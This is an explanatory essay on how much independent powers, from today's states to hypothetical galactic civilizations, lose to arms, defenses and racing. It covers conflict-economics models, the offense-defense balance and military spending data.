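# The Resource Costs of Permanent Defensive Competition Among Independent Powers

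## What is defensive competition, and how can it be costly without war?

Defensive competition is the spending of independent powers on safety from one another, whether or not any of them ever attacks. The powers may be states or, in the distant future, civilizations that each hold a star system or a galaxy. Economists and international relations scholars have long studied what such rivalry costs. Some writers on the very long run argue that rivals could lose a large share of their wealth to arms, shields, racing and watchfulness, so they would do better to bind themselves by agreement or unite under one authority, even if no war threatened. The argument matters most where defending is much easier than attacking, because no power can then conquer another and the most familiar reason for wanting a common authority is much weaker.

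Two neighboring farms might each harvest 100 sacks of grain a year and spend the worth of 10 sacks on a wall, a night watch and a locked reserve. Even if neither has ever raided the other, together they give up 20 of their 200 sacks every year. They would rather eat that grain, and could if each were certain the other would not raid it. But each has reason to keep its defenses, because a household that dropped its guard alone would save 10 sacks and might lose far more.

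Governments have reasoned in the same way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that if Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Nicholson still favoured building, because being the only side without a railway would be worse. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson had not considered the possibility that neither side would build.

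### The terms

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that a defender spends. Jervis asked whether a state needs more or less than one dollar of defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. Defense dominance means that defenders can hold what they have for much less than attackers must spend to take it. Stephen Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, used the term for any situation in which conquest is very difficult, and proposed measuring the balance by the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. If attackers need three times the defender's forces, a state that spends 10 can hold off a neighbour that spends up to 30.

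The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a war between two galaxies. An attacker in Andromeda who fires lasers at the Milky Way must aim using positions that will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. Slower projectiles can steer as they approach, but a defender only needs to nudge them off course.

Millidge's civilizations have reached technological maturity, a state in which nearly all useful technology that physics allows already exists. Among today's states, by contrast, both the balance between attack and defense and opinion about it can shift. Bismarck's quick victories convinced European statesmen that attackers had the advantage, and defense budgets before 1914 were high and reacted sharply to the other side's increases. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, so Europe's spending had rested on a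 mistaken belief. Mature powers would have no new inventions to fear, but they could maintain whatever level of defense they settled on for a very long time.

A multipolar world has several independent powers and no authority above them. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, and a universe in which each galaxy belonged to its first settlers would be too. International relations scholars call the absence of a higher authority "anarchy", which does not imply disorder.

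The opposite arrangement is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world government would qualify, whether a republic or a dictatorship, but so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. A moral code whose followers gave preference to one another might also qualify, if they could monitor and enforce it well enough for everyone to adopt it. A singleton of that kind would differ little from a very good agreement.

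Whether a government is a singleton also depends on which rivals are within reach. Bostrom noted that a government of all Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. By the same reasoning, a government of the Milky Way would not be one if a rival in Andromeda could attack it.

In Jervis's standard account of the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germans regarded their trade and colonies as hostages to it, whatever the British intended.

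The expense of deterrence, as well as suspicion about motives, can lead states to arm heavily. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models this with two states. A state that arms to deter its neighbour pays for those arms year after year, which makes peace worth less to it. Because it then has less to lose by fighting, the neighbour needs more arms to deter it, and peace becomes worth less to the neighbour as well. In the model, arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war, so it has reason to keep some even when an attack is unlikely.

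A strong defensive advantage weakens the security dilemma. Jervis concluded that, among states of roughly equal size, a large enough advantage would make aggression almost impossible and anarchy relatively unimportant. He compared this to domestic life, where people can bar their windows, avoid dark streets or move to a safer neighbourhood, and only criminals need worry about these precautions. But he added that such measures are neither convenient nor cheap. Window bars cost money even though they threaten no one, and the argument for coordination concerns this kind of expense.

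### The argument and its premises

Bostrom remarked that arms races are costly even when they do not lead to war, and counted their avoidance among the advantages of a singleton. He did not estimate the cost. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Independent powers cannot fully trust one another.
2. Each of them therefore buys security.
3. Much of what one power buys cancels what others buy.
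4. A common authority or a binding agreement could avoid the purchase.

If all four hold, there is a case for coordination on grounds of cost alone.

Distrust can persist even among powers that are content with what they have. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that minds, governments and values change. Distance adds to the problem, since a message from Andromeda describes its senders as they were 2.5 million years ago. But rivals need less trust when defense has the advantage, because minor cheating then does little harm. Van Evera argued that states insist on stricter verification when conquest is easy, because a small breach of an agreement can then grow into a large threat. The premise about trust therefore depends on whether verified agreements can replace defensive spending.

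Distrust explains why powers buy some security, but not how much, and the amount is disputed. Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, presented Millidge's analysis in 2026 and concluded that probably little of the universe's resources will go to waste in the long run, because mature civilizations are so hard to dislodge. Jervis's account of arms races supports the same conclusion. When defense takes fewer resources than offense, each reaction is smaller than the build-up that provoked it. For example, if each reaction is a third as large and one power adds 9 units of arms, its neighbour restores its safety with 3, the first power answers with 1, and the total levels off at 13.5. If each reaction were as large as the last, the build-up would never stop.

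An arms race that stops can still stop at a high level of armament, and civilizations are hard to dislodge partly because they have devoted resources to defense. Millidge found that defense is dominant provided both sides are equally capable and equally paranoid. An unprepared civilization with its industry around fixed stars could suffer crippling losses in a first strike.

Even with a favourable ratio of attack to defence costs, the size of the defence budget also depends on the scale of the threat and the warning time. If a neighbour of equal wealth could put 30 percent of its output into an attack, a defender with a three-to-one advantage would need to spend about 10 percent of its own output to be safe. With a thousand-to-one advantage, it would need 0.03 percent. Five such neighbours in alliance would multiply either figure by five. Warning time lowers the necessary spending because,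 as Jervis noted, a state that cannot fall to a surprise attack can wait to mobilize until the danger is plain.

Several questions bear on the size of the bill:

- how much rivals spend on arms, in models and in fact
- whether a defensive advantage cuts that spending or moves it into shields
- whether the spending settles down or goes on for ever
- what it would cost to defend a settled star system or galaxy
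- whether competition favours agents that put security first

Rivals' purchases cancel only when each offsets the military value of the other, as the British and Russian railways would have done. Two farms' walls do not cancel, because a wall offsets a ladder. If neither farm owns a ladder, both walls are insurance against an attack that nobody has prepared. The walls are still a waste for the two farms together, but this waste is harder to remove. A promise never to build ladders would let the households take down their walls only if each expected to have time to rebuild if the other broke its word.

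Some defensive spending also has peaceful uses. Millidge expects that even peaceful civilizations would want much of the sensor network, for science and for protection against natural hazards, so only the part beyond that counts as a security cost. Two tests of the premise are how much security spending is recovered as useful technology and whether a race to settle space uses up what the competitors hope to gain.

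Ending defensive competition saves resources only if the alternative costs less. A singleton, or single top-level authority, would have to spend resources on being able to suppress internal challenges. Bostrom accepted that some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy. In his view, whether the added cost exceeds the gains from coordination depends on the kind of singleton and the severity of the coordination problems. Trying to create a singleton by force could also be costly if its opponents had significant powers of their own. The potential savings therefore depend on what verified agreements can achieve and how much a singleton would spend to stay in control.

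### Waste and catastrophe

Another argument for global authority is that it may be needed to prevent catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored the possibility that some future technology will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. One of his scenarios is a "safe first strike", in which a weapon strongly rewards whoever uses it first. Reliable defense dominance is the opposite case, so the risk of war between powers gives little support to this argument. The argument may still apply inside each power, where a few individuals with a cheap and highly destructive weapon could cause devastation.

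Bostrom mentioned savings only in passing. He listed lower military spending among the other benefits of global governance and noted that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars as a side effect.

The cost-based case rests entirely on these side effects, since nobody dies and no civilization falls. The objection is to waste, which adds up over time. If world output fell by half for ten years, the loss would equal five years' worth of output. Spending 10 percent of output on security would use up the same amount in fifty years, if output stayed level, and the total would keep growing after that.

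How much a very rich civilization should mind losing resources to defensive competition depends on one's values. Someone who thinks that twice the resources allow twice as much good will see a permanent 10 percent loss as losing a tenth of all possible good, while someone who thinks that extra galaxies add little will consider the loss minor.

A comparison that sets catastrophe aside must leave out both the wars an authority might prevent and the tyranny it might become. Bostrom's chief worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

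### Five kinds of cost

Security costs are all the resources that powers give up to guard against or coerce one another. They fall into five kinds: weapons, shields and sensors, designs distorted by fear, racing for unclaimed resources, and enforcement. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind may not reduce another, and may even increase it.

Weapons include forces held only for retaliation. Wiblin advises a galactic defender to keep a hidden second-strike force that can answer a surprise attack with its own bombardment. A disarmament treaty would naturally target such forces.

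Today's military budgets combine weapons with shields and sensors, which block or detect attacks. Millidge's examples of defensive equipment are lasers that push projectiles off course, sentinel outposts far outside the galaxy, and clouds of dust along the likely lines of approach. The same lasers could also carry power between stars in peacetime or burn targets in another galaxy, so a distant rival would have trouble telling whether they were meant for defense, power transmission, or attack.

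Fear also changes what people build for ordinary purposes. A Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy, is an easy target because stars move along predictable paths. Millidge's cautious civilization therefore pulls the hydrogen out of its stars and lives in billions of habitats on irregular orbits, which sacrifices some efficiency. This loss would not appear in a defense budget, but the civilization has less usable energy than it would have had in a safer universe.

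Racing means claiming things early, or claiming more of them, because a rival might otherwise claim them first. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. In space, rivals would race for what the economist Robin Hanson calls the cosmic commons, unclaimed resources that belong to whoever reaches them first.

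Enforcement covers the inspectors, courts, police and surveillance that hold an agreement or an authority together. It need not be expensive. Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person continuously with a wearable device cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output, and savings on crime might more than cover the expense. Enforcing an agreement on a rival galaxy is much harder than monitoring a city. Coordination raises enforcement costs while cutting the other costs, so it saves resources overall only if the cuts exceed the added enforcement costs plus whatever the powers spend on moving from rivalry to the new arrangement.

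## How much do rivals spend on arms, in models and in fact?

In the simplest economic models of conflict, equal rivals with no authority above them spend at least half of their resources on arms. Actual states spend a few percent in most years. The case for coordinating to save resources is much stronger if the models' figure better describes permanent rivals, and whether it does depends on what the models assume.

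### How arms become shares

These models start from a contest success function, a formula that turns rivals' arms levels into chances of winning or shares of the prize. In the most common version, a power with arms g1 that faces a rival with arms g2 wins with probability

p = g1^m / (g1^m + g2^m)

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly an edge in arms improves the outcome. Equal arms give each side an even chance whatever m is. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59 percent of the time if m = 0.5, 67 percent if m = 1 and 80 percent if m = 2. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggested that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, but this is a guess from history. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), surveying the field in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no attempt to estimate such functions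 from data.

If the rivals bargain instead of fighting, p can stand for the share of the prize that each takes. Skaperdas explained that bargaining usually suits both sides better because war destroys part of the prize and its outcome is uncertain. As in Fearon's model, arms still affect the terms, so both sides keep paying for them. They would save money by agreeing to disarm, but Skaperdas pointed out in *Warlord Competition* that without a higher authority, a contract limiting the number of warriors needs warriors to enforce it.

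### Tullock's contest over a fixed prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied spending to win political favors, calculated how much two equal contestants would spend competing for a prize of fixed value.

If the prize is worth Q dollars, a contestant who spends g and wins with probability p expects to gain pQ − g. When both contestants spend g, one more dollar raises a contestant's chance of winning by m/(4g), so it is worth mQ/(4g). Each contestant stops adding dollars when the last one is worth a dollar, which happens at g = mQ/4. Together they spend mQ/2. Dissipation, the share of a prize that rivals together spend on contesting it, is therefore one half when m = 1 and one when m = 2.

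At m = 3 the same formula gives spending of 150 percent of the prize, so the contestants would together pay 12 dollars for a prize worth 8. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that rational contestants never spend more than the prize on average, because anyone who expects a loss can spend nothing instead. Above m = 2 the contestants vary their bids at random, and if they can bid any amount, their combined expected spending equals the prize. Baye and colleagues compared their results with laboratory experiments by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, in which people competed for 8 dollars. Contestants spent 56 percent of the prize when m was 1, slightly more than the predicted half, and 84 percent when m was 3.

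Total waste rises with the number of contestants. According to *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017), n equal contestants together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize when m = 1, so ten contestants spend nine tenths of it.

Unequal stakes have the opposite effect. If two contestants value the prize at V1 and V2 and m = 1, their total spending is V1·V2/(V1 + V2), which is always less than the lower of the two valuations. Suppose a power values its home at 100 and a distant neighbor values it at 10. Together they spend about 9, and the owner has a 91 percent chance of keeping its home. Powers that are mostly content with what they have would therefore spend much less than equal contestants do in the standard result.

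Tullock himself noticed that people spent far less seeking political favors than the size of the favors would suggest. One explanation Hillman and Long report is that groups often lobby for benefits all their members share, so each member leaves the effort to the others. Allies who share a defense face the same temptation.

### Guns versus butter

Tullock's prize stays the same size however much the contestants spend. Powers that arm, by contrast, use up labor and materials that could have produced some of the wealth they are contesting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer built this into a model of "guns versus butter" in 1988. For n equal powers the equilibrium, in which no power gains by changing only its own spending, follows in five steps:

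1. Each power has resources R. It spends g on arms and turns the rest, R − g, into goods.
2. All the goods go into a common pot, which holds n(R − g) if everyone spends the same. Equal arms give each power 1/n of the pot.
3. One more unit of arms raises a power's share by m(n − 1)/(n²g). Multiplied by the size of the pot, this is a gain of m(n − 1)(R − g)/(ng).
4. The same unit of arms takes one unit of goods out of the pot. The power would have received 1/n of it, so it loses 1/n.
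5. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives m(n − 1)(R − g) = g, so the share of resources that goes to arms is g/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

For two rivals the formula reduces to m/(1 + m), the result Garfinkel and Skaperdas derived. With m = 1, two rivals spend half their resources on arms, three spend two thirds, and ten spend nine tenths.

The fourth step explains why these numbers are so high. Because all goods are open to seizure, each of n powers bears only 1/n of the loss when it makes arms instead of goods, and its rivals bear the rest. Among ten powers, one that makes a sword instead of a loaf of bread loses only a tenth of a loaf. If its bread were secure, it would lose nearly the whole loaf.

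If the rivals differ in wealth, the poorer one spends a larger share of its resources on arms. If one power has 100 units of resources and the other has 60, with m = 1, each spends 40 on arms in the model. They divide the remaining 80 units of goods equally, so the richer power gains nothing from its extra wealth. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. Exact equality is a feature of this simple model, but poorer states often devote a larger share of their output to arms.

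The model also implies losses that would not appear in an arms budget. If one power is four times as productive as its rival, and they have equal resources and m = 1, the productive power buys half as many arms as its rival and ends up with a third of the goods, because it gives up more goods for each hour it spends on arms. Skaperdas compared this with the steppe peoples who conquered richer, settled states. The result does not hold under every assumption about production. A power in this position might even do better to reject a useful invention that it could have for free. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, cite work by Francisco Gonzalez showing when this happens, and mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century but did not come into general use until the eleventh. The delay may have had other causes, so the mill is weak evidence.

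### Who can reach whom

The derivation assumes that every power can contest everything the others own. Skaperdas dropped this assumption in a model of warlords who live off a fixed share of what local producers make, plus any income from oil, diamonds or foreign aid.

In one version, the warlords are evenly spaced around a circle and can challenge only their two neighbors. Each stations separate warriors on each border. With m = 1, they spend half of the contested surplus on warriors, regardless of the number of warlords. In the other version, every warlord can challenge all the others for the whole surplus, and with L warlords the share wasted is (L − 1)/L, as in Tullock's contest.

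Both versions leave most people in productive work if the warlords' take is small. If they take a fifth of each producer's output, a warrior's pay equals what a producer keeps, and there is no oil, then 11 percent of the population become warriors on the circle and 18 percent in a free-for-all among ten warlords. An oil discovery moves more people from production into soldiering. With the same take and pay, each extra 100 units of oil income reduces other production by 56 units on the circle and by 92 in the free-for-all, so the discovery makes the free-for-all area barely richer.

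The guns-versus-butter model behaves the same way if each border is a separate contest, with each power's goods at stake equally across its borders and arms on one border useless on another. The share spent on arms is then m/(1 + m), the same as for two rivals, however many powers there are and however many neighbors each has. With m = 1, a power with twelve neighbors divides both its arms and its exposed wealth among twelve borders and still spends half its resources on arms.

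Having more powers in the world therefore increases waste only if weapons can reach beyond immediate neighbors. Land armies mostly cannot, but a long-range missile can be aimed at any of a dozen rivals, which brings the world closer to one where every power competes with every other.

### When anarchy breaks down

Rivals who spend nine tenths of their resources on arms might not remain independent for long. Hirshleifer (1995) found in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way to a hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves too much to be worth defending, according to Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2009) in *Anarchy and its breakdown*.

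Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts Hirshleifer's threshold for decisiveness above one. A small calculation shows why high decisiveness is destabilizing. Suppose two powers always put the same fraction of their resources into arms, and each contest determines how resources are divided for the next. If one power starts with 10 percent more than the other, the ratio between them is 1.1, and every contest raises that ratio to the power m, the decisiveness parameter. With m = 0.5, the ratio shrinks to 1.05 and then to 1.02, so the powers become more equal. With m = 2, it grows to 1.21, then 1.46, then 2.14, and after six contests the stronger power has more than 400 times as much as the weaker.

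At that point the rivalry ends, and the only remaining arms spending is whatever the winner spends on staying in control. Permanent competition therefore requires fairly low decisiveness, or some advantage for defenders that this formula leaves out. If m is no more than about 1, two rivals, or any number of rivals who can reach only their neighbors, waste no more than about half of their resources.

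The survival condition limits waste in a free-for-all. With m = 1, each of n rivals keeps 1/n of its resources after arming. If a power needs a tenth of its resources to survive, no more than ten equal powers can persist.

These limits are less firm without Hirshleifer's assumption that each power acts as a single decision-maker. Hausken instead let individuals within each group decide how much to contribute to the fighting, which tempted them to leave it to others. He found that fighting and production could coexist even at high decisiveness, though such a balance was easier to upset.

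### What states actually spend

World military spending reached 2,887 billion dollars in 2025, or 352 dollars per person, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). This was 2.5 percent of world output, up from 2.4 percent a year earlier. Over the decade from 2016, spending rose 41 percent in real terms, but its share of output rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 percent because economies also grew.

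Spending varied widely around the average. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its output, China about 1.7 percent and Japan 1.4 percent, while Israel spent 7.8 percent and Russia about 7.5 percent. Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion, spent about 40 percent.

The war in Ukraine also loosely fits the paradox of power. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy was about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, yet Russia's military spending was only 2.3 times as large. These figures understate Ukraine's effort, because SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor.

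Countries in major wars have come close to the shares in the models and sometimes exceeded them. Britain spent around 53 percent of its output on its military at the height of the Second World War, according to Our World in Data, whose *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* gives 99 percent for Japan in 1944. The Japanese could not have lived on the remaining 1 percent, so a country can reach a figure like that only by running down what it already owns or drawing on the wealth of others.

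Armed peace costs much less. During the Cold War the United States spent roughly 9 percent of its output on defense in the late 1960s and 6 percent in the mid-1980s. Western estimates usually put the Soviet share in the 1980s at twice the American share or more, and the Soviet economy was smaller. Early modern European governments spent most of their budgets on armies, navies and war debts, but collected only a small part of national output in taxes. Even Britain, which taxed heavily, spent only about a tenth of its national income on the military in its eighteenth-century war years.

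Official figures leave out some military costs. Skaperdas and Vaidya list intelligence, long-term care for veterans, and research that is civilian only in name. *Don’t just click 'download'*, an article on American data, found that by 2018 a fuller measure of the US military burden was about double the usual ones. If the same were true everywhere, world military spending would be about 5 percent of output, still only a tenth of what the model gives for two rivals.

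Spending even a few percent of output on arms is a large loss compared with other losses that economists worry about. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending at about 2.3 percent of output in 2023. They compare conflict costs with deadweight losses, the value of the work and trade that taxes and tariffs discourage. Estimates of these losses range from 0.5 to 2.48 percent of output for taxes and from 0.01 to 0.2 percent for trade restrictions.

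Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far more than the losses from tariffs and taxes. Military spending alone is more than ten times the highest estimate for tariffs, but slightly below the highest estimate for taxes. The costs of conflict exceed the losses from taxes most clearly when actual violence is included. One study they cite estimates the average welfare cost of conflict at 8 percent of consumption over thirty years, and at around half of consumption for many poor countries. Powers that never fought one another would avoid most of that cost, so military spending alone is the right measure for defensive competition.

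### Partly secure property

Two rivals in the model spend half their resources on arms, while the world spends 2.5 percent. One explanation is that most property is already fairly secure. An invader can seize an oil field, but will find it much harder to capture the output of a hospital or a software company, because the staff can leave or refuse to work.

The following calculation extends the guns-versus-butter model to illustrate this. It is not an estimate, and the 5 percent in the example is an assumption. The contestable share, s, is the fraction of output that rivals could take from one another by force or threat. Each power keeps the rest of its output whatever happens.

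One more unit of arms now brings in only s times as much as before. It also costs more, because the power loses all of the secure goods it could have made, 1 − s, plus its 1/n share of the contestable goods. Spending settles where

s·m(n − 1)(R − g)/(ng) = (1 − s) + s/n

If x stands for arms divided by the goods produced, g/(R − g), this gives

x = s·m(n − 1) / (n − s(n − 1))

and arms take x/(1 + x) of resources. When m = 1 the result simplifies to s(n − 1)/n. With s = 5 percent, two rivals spend 2.5 percent of their resources on arms and ten rivals spend 4.5 percent. However many there are, they never spend more than 5 percent.

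| Number of rivals (m = 1) | All output contestable, everyone in reach | All output contestable, only neighbors in reach | 5% contestable, everyone in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 4.95% |

A model by Skaperdas and Vaidya gives a similar result for two parties who divide a fixed income. If 5 percent of the income is insecure and the parties divide that part in proportion to their arms, together they spend 2.5 percent of the income on arms.

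In the same model, spending also depends on how the parties settle disputes. If war would destroy half of the disputed income and the parties bargain with that threat in mind, they spend only 1.25 percent. If they always split the difference regardless of arms, they spend nothing, but that rule is stable only if war is destructive enough. When war would destroy only a tenth of the disputed income, a party that armed could seize nearly all of it from one that had not, so the division must give arms a weight of at least 40 percent to keep the peace.

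The match between 2.5 percent in the example and 2.5 percent in SIPRI's data is not evidence for the model, since a suitable choice of the contestable share, s, can reproduce almost any low figure. The spending data also cannot identify s without a known value of m. Two rivals with s = 10 percent and m = 0.5 would spend 2.6 percent, almost the same as in the example. The calculation does show that modest military budgets are compatible with the guns-versus-butter model. Ukraine's 40 percent is also compatible with it. With two rivals and m = 1, that figure corresponds to a contestable share of 80 percent, which is believable for a country fighting for its existence.

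The contestable share also depends partly on the arms states already have. Some property is safe because it is distant or would be of little use to a conqueror, while other property is safe because its owner has an army or nuclear weapons. The latter would become contestable if the owner gave those arms up. International norms also protect property. Skaperdas and Vaidya credit the institutions founded after the Second World War with limiting wars between states and forcible border changes, but warn that these norms are eroding.

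Today's 2.5 percent is therefore only a rough guide for powers in the distant future. With m = 1 and every power within reach of the others, if 20 percent of resources were contestable, two powers would spend 10 percent of their resources on arms and ten powers would spend 18 percent. If only 1 percent were contestable, they would spend no more than 1 percent, however many powers there were.

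## Does a defensive advantage cut security spending or move it into shields?

A defensive advantage can do either, depending on its size. In simple contest models, a two-to-one advantage shifts all weapons spending to defenses without reducing the total. A hundred-to-one advantage cuts the total to about a fiftieth of what evenly matched rivals spend. Actual powers may save less because the advantage can be expensive to acquire and attackers can join forces.

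### Tilting the odds

Suppose an attacker and a defender both value a prize at V. The attacker spends a and the defender spends d. The basic contest function, with decisiveness of 1, now gives the attacker's arms a weight of b and the defender's a weight of 1 − b:

attacker's chance = b·a / (b·a + (1 − b)·d)

Neither side has an advantage when b = 0.5, but when b = 0.1 the attacker needs nine times the defender's arms for an even chance.

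One more dollar of arms raises the attacker's expected winnings by b(1 − b)·d·V / (b·a + (1 − b)·d)². The defender's gain from another dollar is the same expression with a replacing d in the numerator. Each side stops spending when its last dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. Both expressions then equal 1, so a = d, and each side spends b(1 − b)V.

This comes to 0.25V each when b = 0.5, which is Tullock's result, and 0.09V each when b = 0.1. Spending peaks at an even balance because extra arms are most likely to change the outcome there. An equally large advantage for attackers reduces spending by the same amount. With b = 0.9, each side again spends 0.09V, but the attacker wins nine times out of ten, so low spending does not mean that defenders are secure.

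Even with b = 0.1, the attacker buys weapons and takes the prize one time in ten. The two sides choose their arms at the same time, so the defender cannot deter the attacker by building defenses first.

### Walls before weapons

In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications, which can only protect. They focused on a possible "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends on offensive weapons and all property is fully secure.

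A small change to the contest above shows when this can happen and how much fortification it takes. The calculation is simpler than Grossman and Kim's model, which also covers production. Let the defender's advantage, k, be the number of dollars an attacker must spend to match one dollar of defense, so b = 0.1 corresponds to k = 9. The defender builds fortifications worth d, and the attacker sees them before deciding what to buy.

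1. An attacker who spends a expects to gain V·a/(a + kd) − a.
2. The first dollar of weapons is the most useful one, and it brings in V/(kd). If the fortifications cost V/k or more, even that dollar is not worth spending, so the attacker buys no weapons at all.
3. The defender could build a lower wall and accept some risk. Counting both the wall and the expected losses, the cheapest choice is a wall worth kV/4 if k is below 2. From k = 2 upward, the cheapest choice is to deter the attacker completely, for V/k.

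The table compares this with the earlier case, in which both sides choose at once. All figures are shares of the prize.

| Defender's advantage (k) | Attacker's weapons, both choose at once | Defender's arms, both choose at once | Attacker's weapons, walls first | Defender's walls, walls first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% | 0% | 11% |
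| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

When the defensive advantage rises from one to two, the attacker's spending falls from 25 percent of the prize to zero, and the defender's doubles to 50 percent. Total spending is still half the prize, but all of it now goes to defense. The defender is better off because it no longer loses its home half the time. Beyond an advantage of two, each doubling of the advantage halves the defender's spending.

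The outcome depends on the attacker being able to see the fortifications. If both sides armed in secret, a world without weapons could not last, because nobody would build fortifications against weapons that did not exist, and a few weapons would then be very profitable. The fortifications must also be useless for attack. With k = 9, a power whose defensive arms could double as weapons might strike an equally armed neighbor without spending more and win one time in ten, though it would leave its home territory exposed.

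Rivals are easier to deter when they value each other's homes less than the owners do. If a home is worth 100 to its owner and 10 to a rival, a wall costing 10 is enough to deter the rival even with no defensive advantage, and with k = 9 the wall costs about 1. Full deterrence is the owner's cheapest choice whenever k, multiplied by the ratio of the owner's valuation to the rival's, is at least 2.

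Walls also need upkeep. In a separate paper on territorial disputes, Grossman asked why even peaceful settlements rarely leave the border unfortified. Grossman started from the requirement that promises not to attack be credible and considered, among other factors, how fortifications wear out and become obsolete. A wall that costs a tenth of the prize's value is much more expensive in the long run if its owner has to rebuild it every decade than if it stands for a thousand years.

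### Deterrence that feeds on itself

In Fearon's model, disarmament is limited by a "war constraint": each state must keep enough arms that its rival prefers peace to a sudden attack. The cost of these arms makes peace worth less, so states need still more arms to deter an attack. This feedback can offset much of a modest defensive advantage.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends Fearon's model and uses an explicit contest function in which k can vary. Some invented numbers show how the feedback works in their version.

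Two equal powers each produce 100 a year. They dispute issues worth another 20 a year, which they split evenly in peace, so peace without arms is worth 110 a year to each. The winner of a war would no longer need arms. It would hold all the disputed issues and gain 90 a year from ruling the loser, but would lose 10 a year to lasting damage, so victory is worth 200 a year, while the loser would get nothing. Both powers are so patient that one year's expense hardly matters, and an attacker would put its whole output of 100 into a surprise war.

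With k = 10, spending 8.2 a year on arms would deter an attacker that still valued peace at 110. But the attacker spends the same amount on its own arms, which lowers the value of peace to 101.8 and raises the spending needed for deterrence to 9.6. That lowers the value of peace again, and the required spending eventually settles at 10. With k = 5, it starts at 16 and settles at 30, so the feedback nearly doubles the burden. With k = 4, it never settles, and peace breaks down. With k = 100, each power needs to spend only 0.8, and the feedback adds almost nothing.

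These figures probably overstate the burden. They assume that a power will risk its existence at even odds if the average payoff is high enough, and that it can mobilize everything before its neighbor reacts. A cautious power or one with slow-moving forces would be easier to deter.

Bressler and colleagues offer Germany in the 1930s as an example of an arms buildup making peace harder to keep. Military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent by 1938, and many cities were rationing butter and meat from 1935. Friedrich Fromm, a senior army administrator, warned that completing the rearmament program without going to war would have dire economic consequences. The example is weak evidence for the feedback, since Hitler was arming for conquest from the start.

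### Why an even balance is the worst

In the extended model, two identical states choose their arms, observe each other's choice and decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they face the same choices in the next period. A war eliminates one of them for good.

As long as peace holds, better defense always reduces arms. It lowers an attacker's chance of success, so a smaller force is enough to deter attack, and the savings make peace more attractive to both sides. As defense weakens, arms rise until no affordable level can deter an attack, and war becomes the only outcome.

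Once war is unavoidable, a stronger offense can make states better off. One reason is that spending follows the pattern in b(1 − b)V. States that care enough about the present not to stake everything on the war spend most when the balance is even, and less when striking first matters more than having the larger army. Bressler and colleagues compare two of Napoleon's campaigns. In 1805 he immediately marched 210,000 men into Austria, where an army could live off the land, and took Vienna in just over two months. For the 1812 campaign in Russia, where supplies were scarce and distances long, he spent half a year assembling 685,000 men and lost most of them.

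Wars are also shorter when offense is strong. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each of which either settles the war or ends in stalemate. When offense and defense are evenly balanced, half of the operations end in stalemate, and a war takes two operations on average. The average falls to 1.1 operations if attackers have a ten-to-one advantage. It rises to eleven if defenders have that advantage, because ten in eleven operations then end in stalemate.

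State welfare is therefore highest when defense is strong, lowest when neither side has much advantage, and higher again when offense is strong. The last result assumes that a conqueror needs no arms after winning. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about it because governments have often expected quick victories and ended up in wars of attrition, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

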